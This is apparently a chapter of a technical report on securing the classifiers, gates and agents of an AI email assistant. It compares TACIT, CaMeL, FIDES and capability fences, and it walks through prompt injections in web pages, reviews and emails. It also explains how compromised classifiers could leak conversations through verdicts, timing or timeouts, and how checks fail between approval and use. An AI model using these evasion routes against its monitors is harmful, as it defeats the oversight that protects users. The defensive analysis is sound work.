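The wrapper clearly reduced leaks for MiniMax. The agent leaked secrets in 11 trials without the wrapper and in none with it. If the wrapper had no effect, all 11 leaks would fall on the unprotected side less than once in 2,000 attempts. Claude leaked only twice, both times without the wrapper, which would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The main reason to use the wrapper with Claude is therefore that the compiler applies the same rule to code from either model, whereas a model's own caution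 depends on how its developer trained it.

Both agents completed at least as many ordinary tasks with the wrapper as without it. Claude's large gain may be an artifact of the test, because without the wrapper Claude often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing the task.

The team also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents handle banking, office work, chat and travel while attackers plant instructions in the data. Across two models, one of 1,926 attacks succeeded. A user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews word for word. This counted as a success for the attacker because the other hotel's name appeared in the output. Odersky and colleagues argue that the result doesn't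 show a flaw in the type system, since the policy allowed public reviews to reach the user. That seems right, but it means an attacker's words can still reach a person through any channel the policy leaves open.

They compared these results with published figures for CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system, but not with unprotected agents, so we can't tell how many of the attacks would have failed anyway. They describe the two systems' task completion as comparable, which overstates TACIT's performance in some comparisons. TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in six of the eight comparisons, including office work with OpenAI's o4-mini, where it completed 53% against CaMeL's 81%. In travel with Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, TACIT completed 64% and CaMeL 1%.

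Separate tests checked whether writing typed programs makes agents worse at ordinary work. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models each scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with normal tool calls. Odersky and colleagues credit the clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages. At most 8% of the programs in these tests needed another attempt after the compiler rejected them. On 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax solved 125 with TACIT and 130 without it.

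The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new set of tools needs a few hundred more to describe it. The guarantee doesn't cover leaks through timing, and it depends on trusted components such as the compiler and the second model.

### The email assistant's components as typed code

These tests all involved agents, and nobody appears to have published a test of capture checking in a safety pipeline. The following pseudocode therefore only illustrates how the email assistant's components might look in this style. An agent in TACIT writes new code for every request, but the company's engineers would write these components once, so the compiler would mostly catch the engineers' mistakes rather than tricks in code written by a model.

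```scala
// Exchange classifier: the thin arrow means it holds no capabilities
val classify: Exchange -> Result =
  exchange => fitSchema(model(exchange))

// Log writer: can add lines to one protected log
class LogWriter(log: AppendOnly^):
  def record(ids: Ids, result: Classified[Result]): Unit =
    log.append(result.map(r => oneLine(ids, r)))

// Account service: can read counts of blocks and ask a reviewer
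class AccountService(counts: BlockCounts^, reviewers: ReviewDesk^):
  def consider(block: Block): Unit =
    if block.meansMisuse && counts.thisMonth(block.account) >= 3 then
      reviewers.ifApproved(block.account) { switch =>
        switch.turnOffAssistant()
      }

// Calling code: can open a verdict, but not a conversation
def check(ids: Ids, exchange: Classified[Exchange])
         (using CanAccess[Verdict]): Verdict =
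  val result = exchange.map(classify)
  logWriter.record(ids, result)
  result.map(r => r.verdict).reveal
```

A `^` after a type means the value is a capability. A reviewer can check the marked items in each component's first line against that component's column in the access inventory and question any that aren't listed there.

Suppose an engineer investigating false alarms adds a line to `classify` that saves every conversation to a file. The function now uses a file, so its capture set is no longer empty, and the compiler reports an error. The engineer could change the declared type to allow the file, but that change would appear in code review as a new permission, which a colleague is more likely to notice than a line of debugging code.

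The log writer stores the classifier's explanation without reading it. It receives the explanation in a wrapper, applies a pure function that turns the explanation into a single quoted line, and appends the still-wrapped line to the protected log. In this design, only an investigator's program could open the wrapper.

The account service never has the power to suspend everyone. `ifApproved` waits for a human reviewer and, if the reviewer agrees, creates a switch for that one account. The switch stops working when the block of code ends, and the compiler prevents the account service from keeping a copy.

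The calling code has to open the verdict to pass it on. In TACIT's design, permission to open a wrapper is specific to the type of data inside, so `CanAccess[Verdict]` lets code open a verdict but not a conversation. An insider could still write pure functions that encode parts of a conversation as verdicts and open them one after another, with each revealing about six bits. The limit on the number of verdicts per session is therefore still useful.

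The compiler can't inspect `model`, which stands for the neural network and the hardware that runs it, so the operator has to make sure that neither keeps copies of what it reads. The types also don't guarantee that the verdicts are correct.

### Confining components in Python

Engineers write most AI classifiers in Python, and few companies will rewrite theirs in Scala. Python lets a programmer declare that a function takes text and returns a verdict, but it does not enforce the declaration at runtime, and the function can still do anything its process can.

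LiteLLM's second malicious version included a `.pth` file. Python runs import commands in such files whenever it starts, so the attackers' code could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Careful programming inside a Python program can't prevent this, so the operating system has to enforce the limits.

The OpenSSH developers' method of splitting a program into processes also works here. The start-up program launches the exchange classifier as a separate process. By default, a new process inherits its parent's environment variables, including any passwords they contain, so the start-up program must pass an empty set. The classifier then runs in a sandbox that blocks network access, and it is connected to the outside only by a channel that carries texts in and verdicts out. If no verdict arrives, the caller treats the result as "review".

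Each process also needs a service account, an identity that an administrator creates for a program instead of a person. If all the components share one account, any of them can use whatever permissions the others need. Separate accounts for three of the email assistant's components could look like this:

| Component | Can read | Can change | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | The model's files | Nothing | None | None |
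| Log writer | Nothing | One log, by adding lines | None | None |
| Account service | Counts of blocks | The assistant's on/off setting | Account database only | One database login that expires within hours |

(Every process must also be able to read its own program files.)

Much as in a capability language, the start-up program can open the log in append-only mode and pass the open handle to the log writer, whose own account has no right to open data files. On Linux, however, a process can switch off the append-only mode of a handle it holds and then overwrite earlier records. An administrator can prevent this by marking the file itself as append-only, a setting that the log writer's account can't remove.

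Unlike a pure function, a classifier running in a separate process can keep data between requests. A large model takes a long time to load, so the process has to serve many requests in a row, and compromised code could hold one user's conversation in memory while handling the next user's. It could send that conversation out only through the classifier's verdicts. Restarting the process regularly limits how much it can collect.

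Sandboxes also control access to files and addresses without tracking what happens to the data. Odersky and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to read a private file and to contact a language model in the cloud. The sandbox doesn't stop the agent from sending the file to the model, but TACIT's wrapper does. Odersky and colleagues recommend using both, since a sandbox can contain an attacker who breaks out of the programming language.

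A sandbox alone is nearly enough for the exchange classifier, because the classifier needs no outside connection. If the company replaces its own model with one that a provider hosts, the classifier will need a network connection and a key. The company can give both to a small relay process, which forwards the classifier's text only to the provider.

A single permitted address can be enough for an attacker to steal data. Odersky and colleagues cite a security researcher who extracted users' data through a file service that Anthropic runs. The relay should therefore accept only the two texts, write the request itself and attach the company's own key. A compromised classifier could not then send the conversation to an attacker's account with the same provider.

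## What static restrictions leave open at runtime

Suppose each monitor reads only what it needs, the components exchange short typed messages, and a sandbox limits what each process can reach. Engineers set these limits before Dana sent her first message, and a request can still go wrong even if every component stays within them.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) discusses the "authorization–execution gap", the difference between what a person meant to authorise and what an agent did. Researchers have studied such gaps mostly in agents, so applying their results to monitors is again an inference.

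### A valid verdict can be false

The decision service can confirm that it received one of the exchange classifier's 81 possible verdicts, but not that the verdict is true. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ordinary code can check a message's type, fields and permissions against a fixed policy and reach a definite answer, but judging what a text means is much harder because it takes another language model, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as the first.

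Jacob and colleagues allow their protected agents to exchange only numbers and fixed choices, but acknowledge that an attacker can still deceive the quarantined agent into sending misleading information in the permitted format. They treat this as out of scope because deception leaves the agent's task unchanged, whereas a prompt injection replaces it. That distinction makes sense for agents but matters less for monitors. A monitor only produces a verdict, so an attacker who can make that verdict false has no need to replace its task.

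If a user misrepresents what a dangerous procedure is for, the exchange classifier may wrongly return "allow", and the decision service will then release a harmful reply. This can happen even when all the restrictions hold, because the classifier can make this mistake without sending any text to the decision service or having any power over anyone's account.

In the log, this "allow" looks the same as a correct one. An operator can find the error only by comparing the verdict with other evidence, such as a person's judgement of a random sample. The sample has to include allowed exchanges, because people complain about wrongful blocks but rarely about an answer they wanted. Even then, rare errors are easy to miss. If one allowed exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 allowed exchanges has only about a 10% chance of including a harmful one.

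A further problem is that the action gate must judge what the user wanted. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that an approval reflects an estimate of the user's intent, not a verified fact. It cites an argument based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property.

Compilers deal with this theorem by rejecting some harmless programs along with the harmful ones. That works for a precise property such as "uses no network connection", but nobody has an equally precise definition of what Dana wanted, so the gate has nothing definite to compare the email with. Her later corrections help only a little, because people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out.

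### Hidden text can act through the assistant

The action gate doesn't read web pages, but it judges tool calls written by an assistant that does. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to email a hotel's cancellation terms to Priya, and someone has altered the hotel's page to show a fraudster's telephone number for refunds. The assistant copies the terms into the email, including the number. The gate returns "allow" because Dana's message contains Priya's address, and Priya receives the number from a colleague she trusts.

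The gate still allowed email only to an address the user named, but it had no rule about the body of the email.

Odersky and colleagues state that TACIT has the same limit. Untrusted text can still influence the agent, and TACIT only prevents the agent from acting outside its capabilities. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a similar route between agents, in which a summary of untrusted content may lead a more privileged agent to misuse its authority, as Hardy's compiler did.

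A signed authorisation can still misstate what the user wanted. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses the Agent Payments Protocol, in which agents make purchases under mandates, structured records of what a user has authorised. If hostile text reaches an agent before it drafts a mandate, the agent may write the attacker's wishes into it as though they were the user's, and signing the mandate then protects the wrong instruction. The analysis lists 48 threats, and in 10 of them the mandate's effect differs from what the user intended.

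Most honest emails of this kind contain text from a fetched page that appears nowhere in the user's request. Dana, for example, asked for the hotel's terms because she didn't have them. An operator who notices such text in an outgoing email therefore can't tell from that alone whether the email is honest.

A stronger type system could label the telephone number as coming from a web page and carry the label into the email. The gate would then need a rule for labelled text, and if it refused all of it, Dana couldn't send the terms. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on a set of banking tasks. Their own agent, with its checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off, so the loss isn't inevitable. However good the labels are, they record only where the number came from, not whether the hotel wrote it.

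### Permitted steps can combine into a leak

Dana asks the assistant to summarise a confidential letter about her salary. Later in the same session, she asks it to tell Priya what she has been working on today. The assistant includes the salary review, with the figures. Dana has allowed it to read her mail and to email Priya, so the gate approves both steps. No attacker is involved, and the assistant stays within its permissions.

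Systems that check each action separately can miss such leaks, as Odersky and colleagues point out. TACIT prevents some of them even in long sessions, because private data stays in its wrapper from one turn to the next. The protection covers only data that someone marked as private, so it wouldn't have helped here if the letter had arrived as ordinary mail.

A cache can link steps taken by different people. For example, an engineer might save the assistant's summaries to avoid rereading documents, and file them by document name alone. If two users each have a document called "offer letter", the second user to request a summary receives the first user's. The assistant had permission to read and write the cache, but nobody had checked whether one user's data could reach another through it. A log can have the same effect if a program later reads it and acts on its contents.

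Agents that work together can also exceed what a user intended without any one of them breaking a rule. *Beyond the Mandate* describes chains of sub-agents whose actions are each valid but combine into a purchase the user never meant to authorise.

Reviewing permissions one at a time can't catch these cases, and there are too many combinations to review by hand. For an assistant with 20 tools, there are $20\times19=380$ ordered sequences of two different tools and $20\times19\times18=6{,}840$ of three.

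The email assistant's log records verdicts and account numbers but not which tool ran, so the operator can't yet see when an account reads private data and then sends an outgoing message. Adding the tool's name would reveal this pattern, but plenty of honest work also produces it, such as reading a contract and then emailing a lawyer.

### The gate may check one thing and the tool use another

A check protects an action only if the action uses what was checked. What the action uses can differ from what was checked because something changed in between (a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw) or because the monitor received only part of the action.

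Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send "contract.pdf" to the supplier. The gate confirms that she named the file and the address. Before the email tool opens the file, a colleague saves a new draft under the same name, with internal comments. The supplier receives the comments, even though the gate's decision was correct for the file it checked and the email went only to the approved address.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo and judged that 56 contained a possible flaw of this kind. In one of the test environments, an average of 1.7 seconds passed between the two tool calls involved. A pause that short rarely matters by accident. If a file changes at random $\lambda$ times an hour, the chance that it changes during a gap of $\Delta$ hours is

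$$1-e^{-\lambda\Delta}.$$

For a busy file that changes ten times an hour, the chance is about 0.5% over 1.7 seconds. But the company also asks Dana to confirm the supplier's address before it sends the contract, and if she takes ten minutes to reply, the chance rises to about 81%. Asking a person to approve an action can widen this gap, even though it helps with other gaps. The formula covers only accidental changes, because an attacker can choose when to make the change.

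The mismatch can also exist from the start. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security advisories from three agent products, for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent went on to do. The other 5 involved a later change, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. The counts cover only reported flaws in these products, so they don't show how common each kind is. They suggest that engineers should look for incomplete checks as well as races.

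In the email assistant, this could happen if the developers added a "copy to" field to the email tool but didn't pass it to the gate. The gate would still check the main recipient correctly, but the tool would send copies to addresses the gate hadn't checked. People can also receive incomplete information. *Beyond the Mandate* lists the case in which the summary shown to a user differs from the fields that the user's approval signs.

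A check can even fail when every fact it uses is genuine and up to date. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling and explains it with approvals to change a ticket. Applied to the contract, the sequence would be:

1. Dana approves sending version 7.
2. A colleague saves version 8.
3. Dana approves version 8, then changes her mind and withdraws that approval. She forgets about the first one.

A careless gate asks whether any approval is still in force and whether any approval names the current version. The first approval satisfies one test and the second satisfies the other, so the gate sends a version that Dana has decided not to send. Let $s$ stand for a required fact and $J$ for an approval. The careless gate tests

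$$\forall s\,\exists J:\ J\text{ satisfies }s,$$

which lets each fact come from a different approval. It should have tested

$$\exists J\,\forall s:\ J\text{ satisfies }s,$$

which requires one approval to supply them all.

An operator can't rely on the assistant to notice such problems. Santos-Grueiro gave five language models tasks with a clear authorisation rule, then changed the facts while they worked. When the models weren't told about the change, all five usually finished the task anyway, even if they had a tool that could have revealed the change.

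These failures look like successes in an ordinary log. *Faramesh* (2026) points out that a record of an operation's success can't show whether the decision to allow it was sound under the policy and facts at that moment. A difference between the version the gate checked and the version the tool used is a sign of such a failure, but an operator can see it only if the log records both.

The 2026 survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers devoted to this problem in agents. One is Lilienthal and Hong's. The other found the flaw in ten open-source browser agents, where it arises because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action. Lilienthal and Hong also tested an automatic detector for risky pairs of tool calls, which caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in plans the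 agent wrote.

### Response times can reveal private facts

The types in the email assistant's pipeline limit what its messages can contain, but not how long a component takes to send one or whether it sends one at all.

When the exchange classifier marks a conversation "review", a second classifier checks it, which might take another two seconds. The interface works as designed, and the user receives an ordinary reply with no category or severity attached. But the delay reveals that the first classifier flagged the conversation, which the company had meant to keep in its log.

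Delays also increase the information a verdict can carry. The 81 possible verdicts can carry up to 6.3 bits. If an observer can also distinguish four delays, there are $81\times4=324$ possible signals, which can carry up to 8.3 bits. A compromised classifier could use the extra capacity without sending an invalid verdict.

TACIT doesn't try to prevent leaks through timing or termination, which Odersky and colleagues list among its non-goals. They give the example of code that takes longer to run when a secret has a certain value. The running time reveals one bit about the secret, even though the code is pure in the sense that the compiler checks.

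Their paper gives another example of how easily a definition of purity can overlook timing. Library authors may mark code as safe if its effects are "not observable", such as a cache that stores a function's earlier results. The cache doesn't change any result, but it usually makes a repeated request faster than the first, so anyone who can measure the delay may learn that the function has already processed the same input.

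Garby and colleagues limit their guarantee in a similar way. They proved noninterference, which means that changing protected data doesn't change what an observer can learn from a program's results. Their proof is "termination-insensitive", so it doesn't rule out a program that stops for some secrets and runs forever for others. In the email assistant, a classifier that never finishes causes a timeout, which the caller treats as "review". The conversation doesn't go through unchecked, but the user may still learn something from the timeout.

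An operator would see response times that fall into separate groups by verdict, or timeouts that cluster around a few accounts. Neither proves that anyone is exploiting the timing difference. Long conversations are slower to classify and more likely to need review, so some correlation is normal.

### Programs outside the language follow their own rules

Some of the email assistant's typed code may need to start a program written in another language, such as a converter that extracts text from PDF attachments before the classifiers read them. The compiler can ensure that only that code starts the converter, but it can't check the converter's own code. If a malformed PDF exploits a bug in the converter, the attacker can do whatever the converter's process can do, including reading other users' attachments if they are in the same folder.

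Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that once an agent starts an outside program, TACIT guarantees only that the program was on an approved list. They recommend limiting the list to specific, safe commands, and give `git diff` and sbt as examples. Even a short list may allow more than it appears to. For example, sbt, a build tool for Scala, also runs code from the project's build files.

Tools that an agent reaches through a standard interface create the same uncertainty. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, requires a tool to declare the types of its inputs and outputs but not the access it needs. A tool described as searching files could also run arbitrary commands.

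Bhardwaj's own system, SkillFortify, analyses add-on packages for agents, known as skills, before anyone installs them. It aims to prove that a skill can't exceed its declared permissions, but the proof covers only behaviour that the analysis models. On a test set of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms and scored 96.15% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. These figures imply that it missed 20 of the malicious skills. A skill can pass such an analysis if it does harm within its declared permissions or in a way that the analysis doesn't model.

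An operator monitoring the PDF converter should look for behaviour that its job doesn't explain, such as a network connection, a new process or a read outside its folder. The operating system can record all three, whatever language the converter is written in.

### Trusted components can fail

The company replaces its exchange classifier with a hosted one, and the relay forwards each conversation to the provider. The typed code treats the hosted model as a pure function, which keeps nothing from one request to the next. If an update at the provider makes the model retain data from earlier requests, that assumption becomes false, and one user's text can affect the verdict on another user's conversation. This can happen even though the code still compiles and the relay still sends text only to the provider.

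The operator might notice that the same exchange receives different verdicts depending on which exchanges came before it. A single difference is weak evidence of retained data, because a language model's output can vary from run to run. A consistent link between the verdicts and the earlier exchanges would be a better reason to suspect it.

TACIT depends on the same assumption. Odersky and colleagues say the infrastructure around the model has to keep it from retaining inputs, because the type system can't. They also trust the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the program that runs the compiled code, and the model that reads private data. TACIT also relies on library code that people have marked as safe.

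Mathematical proofs cover some of these components. Researchers have checked by machine that the basic type system behind capture checking is sound. But Odersky and colleagues note that further argument is needed to show that safe mode, the restricted form of Scala that agents must use, provides all its promised guarantees.

Santos-Grueiro's proofs about approvals depend on similar conditions. The services that issue approvals must be honest, every protected action must pass through the check, and the policy must list every relevant fact. If the policy omitted the contract's version number, the gate could follow it perfectly and still send the wrong draft.

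The control interface of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, was a trusted component that failed in practice. Bhardwaj reports that it took a server address from a web link, connected to that server without the user's confirmation, and sent it the user's stored login token. Anyone who persuaded a user to click such a link could then run commands through the user's installation. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in January 2026.

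Limits on individual skills wouldn't have helped, because the attacker gained control of the program that managed them. The email assistant's nearest equivalent is the start-up program, which holds references to everything and creates every sandbox. An attacker who controlled it could start the exchange classifier with a network connection without changing the classifier's code. An operator could detect this by comparing the running processes' permissions with the access inventory.

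### The system changes after the review

When an engineer approves the pipeline, they approve only its current models, thresholds and permissions. Later changes can weaken it without causing a type error.

Suppose the exchange classifier gives each conversation a raw score and blocks those that score above a threshold $t$. If the scores of harmful conversations follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, the classifier misses a share

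$$m=\Phi(t-\mu),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With $\mu$ set 1.28 above the threshold, the classifier misses 10% of harmful conversations. In June the company installs a new version whose scores run half a point lower, and nobody adjusts the threshold. The classifier now misses about 22%. It still returns one of the same 81 verdicts, has no network connection and can't suspend anyone.

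The operator would see the share of blocked conversations fall on the day the version number in the log changed. A similar fall without a new version number would be more worrying, because either the traffic would have changed or someone would have altered the system without recording it.

A permission can also become excessive without anyone changing it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a second file for one part of its task. A fixed list of permissions has to include the file from the start, so the agent can still change the file after that part is finished.

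Santos-Grueiro compared two systems that granted the same extra permissions at the same moments. One withdrew each permission when the reason for it ended, and the other never did. The first refused all 10 later attempts to use an expired permission, while the second allowed all 10. The test forced this situation, so it doesn't measure how often agents misuse old permissions, but it confirms that a permission list that was correct at the start won't update itself when the reason for a permission ends.

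In the email assistant, a reviewer's program might keep its permission to restore Dana's account after her appeal has closed, because the account service failed to revoke it. The program could still restore only her account, but if a later investigation suspended her for a good reason, the program could reverse that decision. A restoration with no open appeal would be a sign of this failure.

The timing of policy changes also matters. *Faramesh* describes a refund system in which someone changes the rules while a request is being processed. Unless the system clearly separates deciding on a request from carrying it out, nobody can tell afterwards which rules applied.

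Some of these gaps will stay open because closing them costs too much or interrupts legitimate work. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* proposes that a security team record each lasting gap between an agent's task and its permissions, name an owner, and either fix the gap or formally accept it. The company could do the same for its monitors, so that an exception granted for a week in March doesn't stay in place only because everyone has forgotten it.

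### What a stronger type system could close

Better types could partly close most of these gaps. The rest depends on what a text means, on events after the check, or on machines and programs that the type system doesn't describe.

| Gap | What stronger types could prevent | What would remain | Why it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| False verdicts | Contradictory or out-of-range values | A plausible verdict that is wrong | Meaning |
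| Influence through the assistant | Page text that loses the label for its source | Page text that is false or unwanted | Meaning |
| Combined steps | Leaks of data marked as private within one program | Leaks across sessions, caches and separate programs | History |
| Differences between check and use | Approvals that omit part of the action | Files that change and approvals that people withdraw | History |
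| Timing and termination | Some code whose running time depends on a secret | Delays from hardware, networks and load | Physical system |
| External programs | Undeclared access by tools written in the same language | Behaviour of programs in other languages | Physical system |
| Trusted components | Some library errors, given a proof | Faults in the compiler, hardware, settings or model service | Physical system |
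| Changes after review | Temporary permissions that outlast a block of code | New models, thresholds and policies | History |

Better types would probably help most when the action that runs differs from the one that was checked. In 12 advisories, the product accepted an approval for one thing as permission for another. A type that tied each approval to every field of the action could reject many such mistakes before the program ran. The design in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) makes this link tighter at runtime by tying each approval to the exact bytes that will run and letting the system use it only once.

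Neither method checks whether Dana should have approved the file. If the assistant misunderstands her and asks her to approve the wrong contract, and she clicks "yes" without opening it, the approval matches the file exactly and the supplier still receives the wrong contract.

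## Adding checks at runtime

A runtime check uses facts that don't exist until a request arrives, such as the recipients of an email or the current version of a contract. Five kinds of check cover most of the gaps left by static restrictions.

| Check | What it observes | Gap it narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Validating values at a boundary | Each value that passes between components | Malformed, contradictory or ambiguous data |
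| Binding approval to an action | The approved action and the one about to run | Changes between approval and use |
| Tracking the origin of data | The sources of every value | Private data or hostile text reaching the wrong place |
| Argument contract | The arguments of one tool call | A permitted tool used on a forbidden target |
| Withdrawing capabilities | Which sources the agent has read so far | Hidden text that triggers a later tool call |

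None of these checks can verify whether a plausible verdict is true. Researchers have tested them on agents, so the results apply most directly to the email assistant's action gate and only by inference to its classifiers.

### Checking the action that will run

Suppose the assistant writes two addresses in the recipient field, Priya's and a stranger's, separated by a comma. A gate that only searches the field for Priya's address returns "allow", but the email tool sends the message to both people. To validate the field properly, the gate has to turn the text into a list of addresses, check each one, and pass that list to the tool instead of the original text. The gate and the tool then can't interpret the field differently.

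Dana's contract needs a further check, because the file can change after she approves it. The pipeline can bind her approval to the exact action with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. Let $a$ be everything she approved, including the recipients, the message and the contents of the attachment. The pipeline stores $H(a)$. Just before sending, the email tool computes the hash of the action $a'$ that it is about to perform, and sends the email only if

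$$H(a')=H(a)$$

and nobody has used or withdrawn the approval. If a colleague has saved a new draft in the meantime, the hashes differ and the tool refuses. The tool must send the same copy of the file that it hashed, since the file could change again before the tool reopened it.

Dongol shows the problem with a looser approval that permits the next email, whatever it contains. A hidden instruction can make the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval, and the monitor then refuses the reply the user wanted. If the approval covers the exact text, only approved replies go out, although their timing can still reveal a private fact, as described earlier. A limit of one email per request has the same weakness as the loose approval, unless the agent sends its planned email before it reads any untrusted text.

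An argument contract, such as the gate's rule about recipients, limits the values a tool accepts. Dongol describes a contract that lets an agent fetch only a newsletter's web page. If hidden text tells the agent to put a secret into a request to the attacker's site, the contract blocks the request. A subtler instruction tells the agent to fetch the newsletter if a secret bit is 0 and the attacker's page if it is 1. The contract blocks the request to the attacker's page, but anyone who can observe whether the newsletter request goes out still learns the bit.

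### Labels that travel with data

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in 2025, keeps a label on every piece of data an agent handles. The label records whether the data came from an untrusted source and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, $x$ and $y$, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

$$U_{xy}=U_x\lor U_y,\qquad R_{xy}=R_x\cap R_y.$$

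Here $U$ is true for untrusted data and $R$ is the set of permitted readers. Nobody can reliably trace which inputs shaped a language model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything the model read.

Such labels could have kept Dana's salary from Priya. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* suggests treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. A letter from the personnel department to Dana would then have two permitted readers, and the check would block its figures from being sent to Priya, even if nobody had marked the letter as private. The same rule would stop Dana from forwarding a hotel confirmation, so the operator would have to let her approve exceptions.

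A second policy in FIDES allows an important action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. If applied strictly, this policy would disable an agent as soon as it read a web page, because everything the model wrote afterwards would be untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results behind variable names, as Willison proposed, but leaves trusted results visible. The policy can then require that an email's recipient come from trusted data while allowing its body to include text from the web. Dana could send the hotel's terms to Priya, but the email would also include the fraudster's telephone number.

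The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, with and without the policy checks. The table leaves out attacks that the benchmark wrongly counted as successful. Its figures for task completion without attacks are unweighted averages over four environments.

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 0 | 42% |
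| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack, but they also kept the ordinary agent from completing many tasks. FIDES recovered only some of those tasks. The paper's introduction says that hiding data reduces task completion by only 6.3% when the checks are off, but the reported loss with GPT-4o is about 24 percentage points. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, the advantage of FIDES over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

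The policy caused many of the remaining failures by design. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. One success was doubtful because FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions from the agent. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a large payment suspicious from its amount and date alone, and changed the password.

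The zeros also depend on labeling fields correctly. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator has no list of attacks in advance, so they have to work out which fields a stranger could write to.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. A planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. A quarantined model later reads that text and extracts values into a fixed format. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks a policy before every tool call.

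The planner has to write code for results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and adapt, whereas CaMeL needs a description of the output's format in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack this, so researchers had to add it, which is a modest job they do once for each set of tools.

CaMeL also uses more tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without a defence. A filter called the Sanitizer achieved similar or better security in the same tests with about half the input tokens of the undefended agent. Those tests used known attacks, though, and Dongol cites research in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve published defences. CaMeL's separation doesn't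 rely on recognising an attack. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that both CaMeL and FIDES increased output tokens by a much larger proportion than input tokens.

The comparison with TACIT showed that CaMeL costs more and handles some kinds of task badly. CaMeL can also miss a leak. Dongol models a program that asks the quarantined model a question and then sends an outsider "1" or "0" depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so the tag check allows the message, but an attacker can make the answer, and therefore the number sent, depend on the user's private notes. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tags values with the conditions that led to them, is meant to close this leak, but Dongol leaves analyzing it to future work. FIDES has a similar limit, since it controls where data goes but not what an observer can infer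 from the agent's choice of tools.

### Withdrawing tools before untrusted text arrives

A capability monitor is simpler than either system. It keeps only a set $C$ of tools that the agent may still use, and allows a call to tool $t$ if $t\in C$. The set changes as the agent reads:

$$C\leftarrow C\setminus D\ \text{ after an untrusted read},\qquad C\leftarrow C\cup G(v)\ \text{ after a trusted input } v.$$

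$D$ contains the tools to withdraw, and $G(v)$ contains any tools that a trusted input, such as a user's approval, restores. Dongol calls the withdrawal a fence. Suppose an agent with access to a user's account number has to summarise an email, and the email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. The monitor withdraws the fetch tool when the agent reads the email, so the call fails. The agent can still write the summary because that doesn't require the tool.

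Dongol defines security by comparing the agent with a hypothetical reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an attacker who can tell two possible secrets apart by watching it could also do so by watching the reference. For example, a user may want her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A hidden instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't. But if the instruction also makes the agent reveal a password-reset code, the agent is not relatively secure.

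The fence theorem states that every plan is relatively secure if the monitor withdraws all the tools a hidden instruction could call at the first untrusted read and never gives them back. A proof-checking program has verified it under these assumptions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan from the user's request before the agent reads untrusted text.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor.
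- Each hidden instruction triggers a single tool call, and the moment at which the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages that get out, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.

The first assumption excludes many agents, including any that choose each step after reading the result of the previous one. The email assistant works that way, so the theorem wouldn't cover it unless the company redesigned it.

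The agent also has to give up its email-sending tool before it reads a hostile email, or in the same step. Suppose it will read a secret after the email. If it gives up the tool after reading both, an instruction hidden in the email can make it send the secret first. Giving up the tool between the two reads protects the secret, but the instruction can still make the agent send whatever it already held in memory. The monitor can safely return the tool once the agent starts a new session with no trace of the email in the model's memory.

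This would stop Dana's hotel errand, since the assistant has to read the page before it can email the check-in time. That isn't a failure under the definition of security, because the reference agent loses the tool too. A monitor that refuses every call meets the definition for the same reason, so an operator has to measure completed tasks separately.

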